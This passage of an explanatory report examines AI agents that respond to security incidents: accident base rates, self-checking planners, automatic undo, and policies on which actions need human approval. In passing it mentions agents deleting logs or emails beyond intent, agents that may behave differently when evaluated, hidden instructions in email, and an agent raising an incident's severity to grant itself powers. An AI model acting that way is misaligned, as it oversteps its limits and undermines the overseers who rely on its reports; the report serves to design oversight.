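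Hochstein predicts such incidents but does not estimate how often they will occur. His prediction is more convincing for agents that can take many kinds of action and keep trying than for one that is allowed to isolate a single laptop and must then stop. A complete record of changes and a reliable way to stop the agents would also reduce the danger.

Security incidents would make it harder to work out what the agent changed. If responders find a disabled account, a changed firewall rule and a missing log file, they have to decide whether the agent or the intruder made each change. A mistake could leave the intruder's change in place or undo a useful repair.

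### Accidents without a denominator

Accident reports leave out how often agents take similar actions without trouble, because successful repairs attract no attention. Nobody has published that number, and it determines how the accidents should be judged. One 13-hour outage would be a very good record if agents had deleted and recreated environments a million times in 2025, but a bad one if they had done so 20 times.

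Publicity has the opposite effect and makes AI accidents seem more common. An outage of one cost-reporting tool in one region would hardly be news if an engineer had caused it by hand. Some stories are also wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention a headline that blamed an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, although the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Their catalogue includes 72 incidents that actually harmed somebody, 32 of them through lost data. These are counts of reported accidents, so they can't show how likely an agent is to delete something.

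Many accidents also remain private. Amazon says it received no customer enquiries about the December outage, so the public might never have heard of it if employees hadn't spoken to a newspaper. Some failures go unnoticed even within the organisation. If an agent mistakes an update for malware and wipes a healthy server, the alert stops, staff restore the service, and the case looks exactly like a successful response to an attack.

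The missing number matters because an agent's value depends on how often it causes accidents. Suppose each repair by an agent saves 1 unit of damage and staff time, while an accident causes a loss of 500 units. The agent is worth using if it causes fewer than one accident in 500 repairs. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, a team would need about 1,500 repairs in a row without an accident. Those repairs would also have to resemble future ones, and a new model, wider permissions or an attacker who studies the agent could make the old record a poor guide.

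An organisation could collect this evidence itself, but it would have to log every change its agents make, including those that cause no complaint, and have someone investigate a random sample to find out whether each change was warranted. It would also need the same records for its human staff, who sometimes make mistakes such as deleting the wrong database.

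## Checking and undoing actions by machine

An organisation that can't yet show how often its agent causes accidents can still limit the damage from each mistake. Software can check a proposed action before the agent carries it out and reverse it afterwards if something goes wrong. Checking an action requires predicting what it will do, and undoing it works only if the harm is reversible and noticed in time.

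### Acting only when the predictions agree

In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) put a language model inside a loop that can decline to choose an action. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time left until recovery. Examples would be patching a flaw that doesn't exist or shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack. Nobody knows an action's true effect in advance, so the loop treats disagreement among the model's predictions as a warning sign.

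1. The model reads the logs, a description of the system and the actions so far, then proposes several next actions (three in the tests).
2. The same model predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one.
3. A formula turns the spread of these predictions into a consistency score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the loop selects the action with the shortest predicted time.
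5. Otherwise it selects nothing and seeks feedback on the action it would have chosen, for instance by trying it on a "digital twin" (a virtual copy of the network) or asking an expert. It adds the feedback to the model's instructions and returns to step 1.

The loop adds each selected action to a plan, which a security operator receives as advice. With the settings used in the tests, the score is

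consistency = exp(−0.9 × variance of the predicted times)

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the researchers' example, the model responds to a possible SQL injection by proposing to isolate the database server, block the sender's address or update the firewall. If it predicts that 10, 12 and 11 more actions would be needed, the variance is 2/3 and the score is 0.55. If it predicts 5, 60 and 120, the score is practically zero.

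The researchers present the first set of predictions as similar, but the 0.9 threshold in their tests would reject it. Even 10, 10 and 11 would score only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be identical to pass. They then tie for the shortest time, and the loop chooses among them at random.

The score compares predicted recovery times and does not account for how disruptive the actions are. If the predicted recovery time is the same for isolating the database server as for blocking one address, the loop may select either, although isolation takes a service offline. An organisation can add its own rules, such as a requirement to keep a service available to customers.

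### What the threshold guarantees

The researchers wanted the loop to accept a hallucinated action at most 5% of the time. To set the threshold, they collected 100 cases in which they had confirmed by hand that the model's preferred action was hallucinated, and took the 96th lowest consistency score. A new hallucinated case is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among those scores, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 5/101, just under 5%.

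This argument works for any model and any scoring formula, but a 5% target requires at least 19 cases and a 1% target at least 99. With fewer, the loop would reject everything.

It also assumes that the cases are independent and that new ones come from the same distribution. A new type of attack or a change to the network could break that assumption, and an intruder could break it deliberately by planting misleading log entries.

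The 5% is the chance that the loop accepts the preferred action when that action is bad. The share of accepted actions that are bad can be much higher. Suppose the loop meets the guarantee by accepting 5% of bad preferred actions, and that it accepts 60% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 preferred actions are bad, it accepts 5 bad actions and 540 good ones, so fewer than 1% of accepted actions are bad. If 800 are bad, it accepts 40 bad actions and 120 good ones, so a quarter of accepted actions are bad.

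The guarantee also covers only one attempt. Feedback changes the model's instructions, so later proposals no longer come from the distribution used to set the threshold. Even if the 5% chance of accepting a bad action still applied to each new attempt, and the attempts were independent, a model that proposed only bad actions would have about a 40% chance of getting one accepted within ten attempts. Hammar and colleagues suggest that an operator can stop the loop if it hasn't settled within roughly two to ten rounds.

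They also prove that the loop eventually settles on the best action, but only if the model's proposals match the ideal probabilities given the evidence and the feedback is right on average. No one has shown that a language model meets the first condition.

### Tests on recorded attacks

The researchers tested the loop on logs from 25 incidents in four public collections, including ransomware, web attacks and multi-stage intrusions. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they trained for incident response. Its plans took an average of 12.02 actions to complete the recovery, 26% fewer than the 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models from 2025. The researchers report reductions of up to 30%.

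The number called "recovery time" is a count of actions, so a step that takes a minute, such as blocking an address, counts the same as one that takes two hours, such as copying a disk.

The loop requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. Each time, the model received a written explanation of why its proposed action would or wouldn't work. The larger models apparently planned without such explanations, and the action count excludes the requests, so part of the improvement comes from extra help. A real SOC would need an accurate digital twin or an available expert to provide this feedback.

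The system's rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6% when it could not reject its own proposals. The rejection threshold therefore prevented about two-thirds of them. This is fewer than a 5% acceptance rate might suggest, probably because some were accepted on later attempts.

### Two planners that simulate the whole recovery

The trained model comes from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, which Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their planner has no threshold and always chooses an action. It looks up current information about the threats named in the logs, proposes three actions and simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each. It then chooses the action with the shortest simulated recovery on average.

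A recovery counts as complete when the planner predicts that six stages are finished: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service. Requiring the evidence stage matters because a planner that minimises time might otherwise skip it. In one of the researchers' examples, preserving evidence takes 120 of the 151 minutes.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that also predicts which alerts should follow its chosen action and compares them with the actual alerts. If the two differ significantly, GPT-5.2 generates another explanation of what the attacker is doing, and the agent plans again. For example, the agent might block one address on the assumption that a single computer is infected. If a second computer then raises alerts, the agent can revise that assumption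 before choosing its next step.

| | Loop with a threshold | NDSS planner | Agent that revises its picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Same training method as the NDSS planner | 68,000 | 50,000 |
| Use of predictions | Rejects proposals when they disagree | Chooses the shortest simulated recovery | Does the same, then compares predicted alerts with actual ones |
| Reported reduction in recovery time | Up to 30% | Up to 22% | Up to 23% |

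The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies graded the plans differently. The NDSS planner's advantage also varies between collections. The next table compares its average with the best large model's average on each collection.

| Collection | NDSS planner | Best large model |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 14.39 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 12.71 (o3) |
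| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

No large model did well on all four, so the planner's overall average of 13.46 is still clearly better than Gemini's 16.21. But its only big lead over the best competitor is on CSLE-IDS-2024, which Hammar co-created. The attacks in that collection include several that the researchers also ran to produce training examples. (Those runs gave them 500 examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote the rest.)

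Training contributed the most to the result. The average rose from 13.46 to 25.68 without training, to 20.87 without simulation, and to 14.68 without the threat information. Even the untrained model was good at choosing the right type of action, and Hammar and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught it to write actions in the style of the reference answers. If the graders favoured that style, the comparison with larger models is partly unfair.

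The agent's revisions helped less than its training or simulation, possibly because most of the test plans needed only about five actions. GPT-5.2 both advised the agent and graded the plans. The agent was worst at predicting alerts during normal activity, with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.86 for the most common combination of attack tactics. Its comparison of predicted and actual alerts may therefore be least reliable after a successful repair, when the network should be back to normal.

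The instructions for simulating a recovery also allow each stage to change only from unfinished to finished, so if an intruder returns through a spare login key, the simulation can't mark containment as having failed.

Planning also takes time. Gao and colleagues' agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one high-end graphics processor. CrowdStrike reports that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move to another machine. A person on duty could often approve a simple block before the agent finished planning.

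### When the model is consistently wrong

Agreement between predictions is weak evidence when they all come from the same model. Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, saw Claude repeatedly make the same mistake about a failed cache. Three predictions based on that mistake would probably agree, and the loop would accept the action. The threshold protects against this only if such mistakes were common in the cases used to set it. They would then have raised the threshold, perhaps until the loop rejected almost every action.

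Simulation has the same weakness. If the inventory wrongly lists the payroll server as a test machine, the model will predict that wiping it is harmless, possibly in all nine simulations. AIDA had a separate challenger criticise conclusions, but the challenger read the same evidence.

Hammar and colleagues state a condition under which simulation is certain to filter out hallucinated actions, provided that at least one of the proposals is good and there are enough simulations:

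δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest amount by which any useful action shortens the recovery, η is the largest total error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, J is the longest true expected recovery, and J′ is the longest predicted one. If J and J′ are both 13 steps and every useful action saves at least one step, the condition holds only if the total error in the model's probabilities stays below 0.3 percentage points in every situation. Gao and colleagues' similar model predicted the state of the recovery exactly right in 98% of test cases, which is very good but far short of the required accuracy. The filter can still work when the condition fails, as the better test results with simulation suggest, but without a guarantee.

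More proposals don't necessarily help either, since they may all contain the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the filter is imperfect because the model predicts the outcomes of its own actions, and they want people to oversee critical decisions. A digital twin provides more independent evidence, but only if it includes the relevant facts. A twin built from the faulty inventory would also show the payroll server as a test machine.

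### Undoing what made things worse

Undoing an action doesn't require an accurate prediction of its effects. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services and reverses its own failed repairs. Under its "no regression" rule, a repair must not leave the service worse off than before.

The system measures that condition with a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. Before a repair, it records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. The changes stay unless the score has risen or the system has crashed, in which case a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

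The score can rise temporarily during a repair. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the system keeps the change. In another, a bad software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and undoing the change returns it to 15. Users are still affected while the score is higher, so the rule limits lasting damage but does not prevent brief outages.

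Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 problems from AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 |

The test is small, the model is old, and Fu and colleagues note that AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards. But the difference is large, and a plausible explanation is that without undo, each failed repair leaves changes that make the next one harder.

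The rule assumes that only one agent may change the system at a time, that each repair has a limited number of commands, and that undo restores the recorded state exactly. To meet the last assumption, STRATUS refuses destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Disabling an account instead of deleting it follows the same principle. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo isn't practical for every change, especially when other systems are involved.

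A staged rollout limits how much there is to undo. If a new rule for quarantining files is meant for 10,000 computers, software can first apply it to 100 and wait for complaints or failures. But a rule that breaks 1% of computers would break none of those 100 about 37% of the time. The other 9,900 would also remain exposed to the attack during the wait. Staging can't help with an action on a single server.

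Being able to undo an action quickly lowers the probability of a real attack needed to justify it, but how much depends on how reliably the undo works. Suppose needlessly disabling an account causes a loss of 1 unit if software reverses it within minutes and 10 units if nobody notices until morning, while disabling it during a real attack averts a loss of 20 units. The threshold is then about 5% if the automatic undo always works, about 9% if it works 90% of the time and about 33% if it never works.

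### Snapshots and changes outside the system

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's state, but this also removes legitimate changes made since. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes 300 tests of undoing one change to the software around an AI agent while keeping a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Restoring a narrower snapshot, containing only what the first change had touched, succeeded in all 300 tests when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part.

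A single repair may change a file, a database and an outside web service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it. Software could then restore snapshots where they exist and elsewhere take a compensating action, such as cancelling an order. The proposal does not settle when an agent should roll everything back rather than repair a partial failure.

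Restoring a system to an earlier state can create new problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat a request to an outside service after a restore but word it slightly differently, so the service treats it as new. A restore can also bring back withdrawn permissions, which could make a stolen password work again during an intrusion. One remedy is to queue outgoing actions until the whole set has passed its checks. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working notes together with the system but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, which should make the agent less likely to repeat it.

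These methods are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and reversing effects outside the agent is even rarer.

### Why containment can look like a failed repair

STRATUS repairs faults, and its undo rule could do harm if a SOC applied it unchanged to attacks. When a SOC isolates an infected server, it deliberately makes a service unavailable. This would raise the severity score, and the undo agent would reconnect the server.

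The score also leaves out most of what matters in an intrusion. For instance, it wouldn't change if the agent removed a spare login key or deleted the only record of the attack. The system would not undo the deletion if its filter for destructive commands missed it.

An intruder also violates the assumption that only one agent is changing the system. If the intruder adds a back door during a repair, reversing the agent's commands won't remove it, and restoring the earlier state may bring back malware the agent had just deleted.

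A security version would need a score that includes how much access the attacker still has. Nobody can measure that directly during an incident, and an agent that estimates it would again rely on its own predictions. A SOC could instead exempt containment from automatic undo unless new evidence shows the alert was false, and use the health score only for ordinary repairs.

### What undo can restore

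*POLAR* (2026) explains that in planning theory, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the state that preceded it. By that definition, most remediation is only partly reversible.

| How much of the earlier state returns | Examples | What remains changed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all | Unblocking an address; releasing a file from quarantine | Connections or work that failed in the meantime |
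| The setting, but not its effects | Re-enabling an account; reconnecting a server | Missed jobs, which staff have to rerun |
| Everything up to the last copy | Restoring a wiped disk | Newer data and the contents of memory |
| All of it, unsafely | Bringing back a leaked password; removing a security patch | The attacker may be able to get in again |
| None | Deleting the only copy of a log | The evidence is gone |

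An automated system can't undo a data leak because it can change only the organisation's own systems. The attacker has a copy elsewhere and may have sold or published it. An organisation can make some leaked information useless, for example by replacing a password, but it can't replace a patient's medical history.

Remediation can also destroy evidence. A computer's memory may hold the only trace of which programs the intruder ran, and switching the machine off erases it. A backup from the night before the attack contains no record of what the intruder did. Even a successful rollback can destroy evidence by replacing the compromised disk with a clean one. The NDSS paper's example plan therefore disconnects the infected server and copies its disk before wiping it, although the copy doesn't preserve what was in memory.

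### Disabling a suspected account

Suppose someone signs in to an accountant's account at 02:10 from a country where the company has no staff and starts downloading files. An agent estimates a 60% chance that an intruder is using the account.

The model proposes disabling the account, ending its open sessions or blocking the foreign address. It predicts that recovery would take four more actions after either of the first two, and five after the block. The consistency score is 0.82, below the threshold of 0.9, so the loop selects no action and runs a search for more information. The search shows that the address belongs to a commercial service that lets users change addresses within seconds, so blocking it would be nearly useless. It also shows that the account runs a payroll export at 03:00.

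In the next round, all three proposals involve disabling the account, and the model predicts four more actions for each. The score is 1, and the loop selects one of the proposals. The predictions don't include the consequences of a missed payroll export unless somebody has added a rule for them.

If company policy lets software disable an account without a person's approval, the software first records the account's permissions and saves the list of open sessions as evidence. It then disables the account and ends the sessions, because some services would otherwise keep them open. It doesn't delete the account, since permissions in Windows networks are tied to a hidden identifier and a new account with the same name wouldn't inherit them.

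A health check at 02:15 finds that the alert has cleared and every service is running. At 03:00 the payroll export fails. If the severity score gives 1 point for an alert and 5 for a failed service, it has risen from 1 before the account was disabled to 5. STRATUS's rule would re-enable the account, but only if health checks were still running at 03:00.

Re-enabling the account would be a mistake on this evidence. If an intruder with access could do another 20 units of damage, the expected loss is 12 units, more than the 5 units saved by running the export. A better option is a compensating action, in which software runs the export under a temporary account with only the permissions it needs and leaves the accountant's account disabled. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes allowing an action only while stated service conditions hold. A condition that payroll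 must run would have prompted the agent to arrange the temporary account before 03:00.

In the morning, a colleague phones the accountant, who says she was travelling and had signed in to finish a report. Software re-enables the account and compares its permissions with the saved record. She has lost a few hours of access and perhaps some unsaved work. If someone else had signed in while she was asleep at home, the account would stay disabled, but the intruder would still have every file downloaded before the sessions ended.

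## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Software could disable the accountant's account only because company policy let it act without approval. Somebody has to write that policy before knowing which accounts or servers future alerts will concern. Requiring approval for too few actions lets serious mistakes through, while requiring it for too many slows the response and leads reviewers to approve requests without reading them.

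### Official advice on agents and playbooks

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), one of the six, announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers AI agents in general, not just those that respond to attacks.

The agencies recommend requiring a person's approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. They suggest putting the check wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. Any request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies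 favor "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

In one scenario, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patches and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. Requiring a single approval for the whole job might not prevent this, since a busy manager could mistake it for a routine patch and approve it. The reviewer has to see the deletion as a separate request.

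The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is more workable as a limit on what an agent may do by itself, since taken literally it would rule out most remediation and leave few high-impact actions for anyone to approve. The agencies support this reading by also asking for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own. Each organisation still has to decide what counts as high-impact, so two companies could follow the advice and have very different policies.

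Official advice on older automation is more favourable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as responses that a playbook can carry out automatically, and notes that automation can match the speed of attackers who automate. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and disrupt services. SOAR platforms usually don't suit organisations that lack an experienced security team or have only just set up a SIEM. The centre's version for executives adds that automated actions shouldn't get in the way of the people handling the incident.

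Automatic credential revocation is acceptable in a playbook because whoever wrote the playbook has already approved that kind of case, but it might need approval if an agent proposed it. An organisation can combine playbooks and agents by letting an agent investigate freely but act only by triggering a playbook, which checks its conditions before it runs.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

In August 2026, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published a method for recording such decisions, the Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarises for SANS, a security training organisation. It is a table with a row for each workflow in which an AI system's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Zeltser argues that the decision should concern kinds of action, not whole agents, and he distinguishes five:

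- Read: search logs, tickets or mailboxes.
- Write: make a change that the AI can reverse in the same system, such as isolating a computer.
- Send: communicate outside the team, for instance by emailing customers about a breach.
- Spend: commit money or other resources, such as renting replacement servers.
- Delete: remove something that comes back only from a saved copy or a rebuild, if at all.

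Each kind of action gets its own level of autonomy.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work |
| Advisory | The AI recommends an action and a person carries it out |
| Supervised | The AI carries out each action after a person approves it |
| Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits and a person handles exceptions |
| Independent | The AI acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards |

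An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes at the Independent level but delete messages only at the Supervised level. If it moved the messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, the organisation could let it handle routine removals alone.

The rest of the row lists the person accountable for the AI's actions and the "gate", the point at which somebody can approve, override or reverse an action. It also lists the remaining risk, the events that would reopen the decision and an expiry date. When a row expires, any autonomy level above Supervised drops back to Supervised until the accountable person renews the row. A significant change to the model also reopens the decision, because the agent's level of autonomy was based on how it performed with the old model.

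Stopping a suspicious program counts as Delete because it erases what the program held in memory, even though staff can start the program again. Isolating a computer counts as Write whether it is a receptionist's laptop or a payroll server, so the Write row also needs limits on which machines the agent may isolate.

In Zeltser's example row for isolation, an analyst approves each isolation at first, and a more senior responder approves any that involves a server or more than five workstations. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when a high-confidence detection fires. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for returning the agent to the Supervised level.

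His numbers are only illustrations, but a company that copied them could be too cautious about laptops. By the earlier figures, an agent that isolated four infected laptops and two healthy ones would have averted 80 units of loss and caused 2, but it would then lose its autonomy. A better trigger would compare the false isolations with the attacks the agent contained.

Three months without mistakes can also be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the agent correctly isolated ten laptops in that time, its true error rate could still be about 25%. That record is enough evidence to let it isolate laptops without approval, but far too little to let it wipe a server with no backup. Its record with laptops also may not apply to servers.

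Zeltser is stricter about agents that read untrusted material, such as incoming email, because an attacker can hide instructions in it. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* notes that some companies have admitted this problem may never be solved. For these agents, Zeltser recommends keeping costly or hard-to-reverse actions at the Supervised level or below, or tightening their limits. Agents that investigate intrusions read untrusted material all the time, so his advice applies to most agents a SOC would use.

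### Approval, interruption and audit

Approval before each action is the only one of these checks that can prevent a mistake altogether. It also uses the most staff time, and automation bias makes it less reliable than it looks. It works best for rare actions with serious consequences, because reviewers then have few enough requests to read each one properly.

A person can instead watch the agent work and interrupt it. This helps only if the action takes longer than the person needs to notice a problem. If an agent starts isolating 1,000 healthy computers at 50 a minute, an analyst who stops it after two minutes keeps 900 of them connected. If the agent deletes a log file, the file is gone before anyone can react. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An organisation that relies on interruption may therefore have to slow the agent down, for instance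 by having it pause after every 20 machines.

A later audit causes no delay, but it can only limit the damage from a mistake and prevent a repeat. It works well for frequent, minor mistakes, such as blocking a harmless address, because a modest sample will contain several. Audits are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If one of about 99,000 dismissals is a real attack, as in the earlier example, an auditor who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

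Dismissals are hard to control, and a policy can easily overlook them because closing an alert doesn't seem like an action. By Zeltser's test, closing an alert is a Write, since the AI can reopen the ticket at any time. But nobody will reopen it unless they learn that the dismissal was wrong, and by then the attacker may have finished, and reopening the ticket won't undo the harm.

Software can identify some of the riskier dismissals without relying on the model's judgement or confidence. For example, it can use the search log to find dismissals that followed only empty searches. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, sending all of these to an analyst would have meant reviewing 18% of the investigations and could have caught up to 35% of the missed attacks. Attacks are much rarer in a working SOC, so the same number of reviews there would catch far fewer.

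### A small model that decides when to ask

A rule that covers a whole kind of action applies the same way to every case. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that such rules interrupt people with many routine requests, so people learn to approve even important requests without checking them. Their alternative is a small language model that classifies each action an agent proposes as one to execute, refer to a person or refuse.

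The model reads the user's task, the agent's previous steps, the proposed action and any stored notes about the user's preferences. It should execute actions whose effects are clearly contained, such as looking up a record. It should check with the user when the action could be legitimate but something is missing or uncertain, for example when two files have the same name. It should also check before a single drastic step, such as disabling an account. It should refuse to leak data or destroy audit evidence, whatever the user wants.

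An operator can adjust how often the model asks. If "refuse" is its most probable answer, it refuses. Otherwise it executes the action when

P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)] ≥ τ

and asks when the ratio is lower. Here τ is a threshold that the operator sets between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives 60% to executing, 30% to asking and 10% to refusing. The ratio is 0.67, so the model asks if τ is 0.68 and executes if τ is 0.5. In the researchers' tests, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

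Chen and colleagues trained the model on 7,767 proposed actions and tested it on another 1,436. About half the cases came from business software such as chat, file sharing and health records, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each case with the right response, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

| Model | Correct responses | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
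|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (SAFETY SENTRY before training) | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

The trained version does far better than the untrained one, and the check adds only about 1.6 seconds per step. But the general models weren't trained on the researchers' rules, so their lower scores probably come partly from applying different standards for when an agent should ask.

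The 5% rate of acting without asking may also be optimistic. When the researchers trained the same design again for another experiment, the rate was 16%, although overall accuracy was nearly unchanged at 89.5%. In a separate test with different agents proposing the actions, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%. Even at 5%, an agent that attempts 20 actions needing approval has about a 64% chance of carrying out at least one without asking, if the errors are independent.

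The researchers also tested SAFETY SENTRY on an email service that they had kept out of its training. It was right on 169 of 198 actions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 160, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two models may also have been scored against different versions of the labels, which would make the comparison unsound. SAFETY SENTRY's rate of needless questions was 16.5%, which fits 16 of 97 actions, and Opus 4.7's was 11.5%, which fits 9 of 78, but with the same labels both rates should be out of the same number of actions.

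The test included no software for responding to attacks, and the training rules could cause problems in that work. The model is trained to refuse to disable many accounts at once when the aim is to disrupt a service. A security operations center (SOC) that disables 200 stolen accounts is also deliberately disrupting a service, but for a good reason, and nobody has tested whether the model can distinguish the two cases.

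A more general objection is that a model again determines when people are asked, whereas the six agencies want designers or operators to decide that. An operator who sets τ controls roughly how often people are asked, but not about which cases. In an intrusion, the agent's previous steps include log entries that the attacker may have written, so the same text could mislead both the agent and the model checking it.

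Chen and colleagues describe their model as one layer of defence among several, and the agencies suggest a second agent to check tasks against policy. An organisation could use the model as one such layer by keeping a written list of actions that always need a person's approval. The model could request approval for other actions but never waive it for those on the list, so its errors would do no harm for the listed actions. But people would still receive every routine request on the list, which is the problem the researchers set out to solve.

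### The delay that approval brings back

Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, tells IT-Online that a company can automate an entire investigation and still have the response wait for one person's approval. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* makes the same complaint but rejects removing people altogether. It reports that the teams coping best tend to sort actions by how reversible they are rather than by how serious the alert is.

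Slankamenac proposes that people approve narrow classes of action in advance. The agent could gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval. Actions that are harder to reverse or affect more systems would need a person's approval, and the agent would have no means of taking some of them. The organisation would still rely on human judgement, but people would exercise it in a meeting with the relevant managers instead of alone in the middle of the night.

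Advance approval has the same weakness as a playbook, because the people who give it can't see the specific incident. It therefore has to cover a narrow class of actions, and its conditions shouldn't depend on the agent's own opinion. For example, approval to isolate up to five workstations could apply when the endpoint tool detects mass encryption, but making it apply when the agent is confident would leave the decision to the agent. The cap also has to apply across incidents. With a limit of five per incident, an attacker who can fake 40 incidents in a night could cause 200 isolations.

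Slankamenac suggests that leaders may have to accept that one or two per cent of such actions will be false positives that someone must reverse by hand. The base-rate problem makes a rate that low hard to achieve. A trigger such as mass encryption could produce fewer false positives than most because ordinary software seldom encrypts many files at once, although a backup program might. For laptops, though, a company can accept a rate far above two per cent, as the cost threshold showed.

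Limits written into an agent's instructions are also unreliable. The assistant that deleted more than 200 emails did so after losing an instruction. Slankamenac says that if an agent needs approval to disable privileged accounts, it should have permission to do so only through an approval step. The agencies similarly recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

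### A ransomware case

Suppose that at 02:40 on a Sunday, a security tool detects a laptop in the accounts department encrypting files. The laptop's user has just signed in to the main file server with an administrator's account. A backup server has also raised a minor alert about an unfamiliar scheduled job. The only analyst on call is at home. The table gives one possible policy, using Zeltser's levels.

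| Action | Blast radius of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Level | Evidence that would justify raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the backup server's alert | The whole company, if the intruder is there too | The ticket, yes; the lost time, no | Advisory until the incident is over | The agent catches nearly all of the test attacks that staff hide in its normal queue |
| Change the incident's severity | Too low, and nobody wakes up; too high, and somebody wakes up for nothing | The rating, yes; the lost time, no | Independent for raising it, Supervised for lowering it | Past reductions match what responders concluded after a full investigation |
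| Isolate the laptop | One person's work | Yes, in minutes | Conditional, up to five workstations | Many warranted isolations and few complaints, including on busy weekdays |
| Isolate the file server | Everyone who uses its files | Mostly; some unsaved work is lost | Supervised, or Conditional if the server itself is encrypting files | Drills show that staff can reconnect it quickly and that approval takes too long |
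| Disable the administrator's account | Every job that runs under it | Yes, but staff must rerun the failed jobs | Supervised | An up-to-date list of those jobs, and a successful trial of running without the account |
| Wipe and rebuild the file server | Its services for days, its newest data and the evidence | No | Supervised, after staff copy the disk and memory | Probably none |

The alert from the backup server is the easiest to misjudge. An unfamiliar scheduled job is usually harmless, so on an ordinary night the agent might reasonably close the alert. But ransomware groups target backups, so the same alert is much more likely to signal an attack while another machine is encrypting files. The policy therefore lets the agent recommend a dismissal but leaves the decision to the analyst. Before it is given more autonomy, the agent would have to catch about 60 hidden test attacks in a row,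 which would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20. The tests need to be hidden in the normal queue because the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

Raising and lowering an incident's severity require different levels of approval because a needless increase wakes an analyst, whereas an unjustified reduction could leave an attack running all weekend. But this works only if raising the rating does nothing except alert a person. If the policy also let the agent isolate servers in any "critical" incident, the agent could give itself that power by changing the rating. Its powers should depend on facts it can't change, such as a machine's type in an inventory it can only read.

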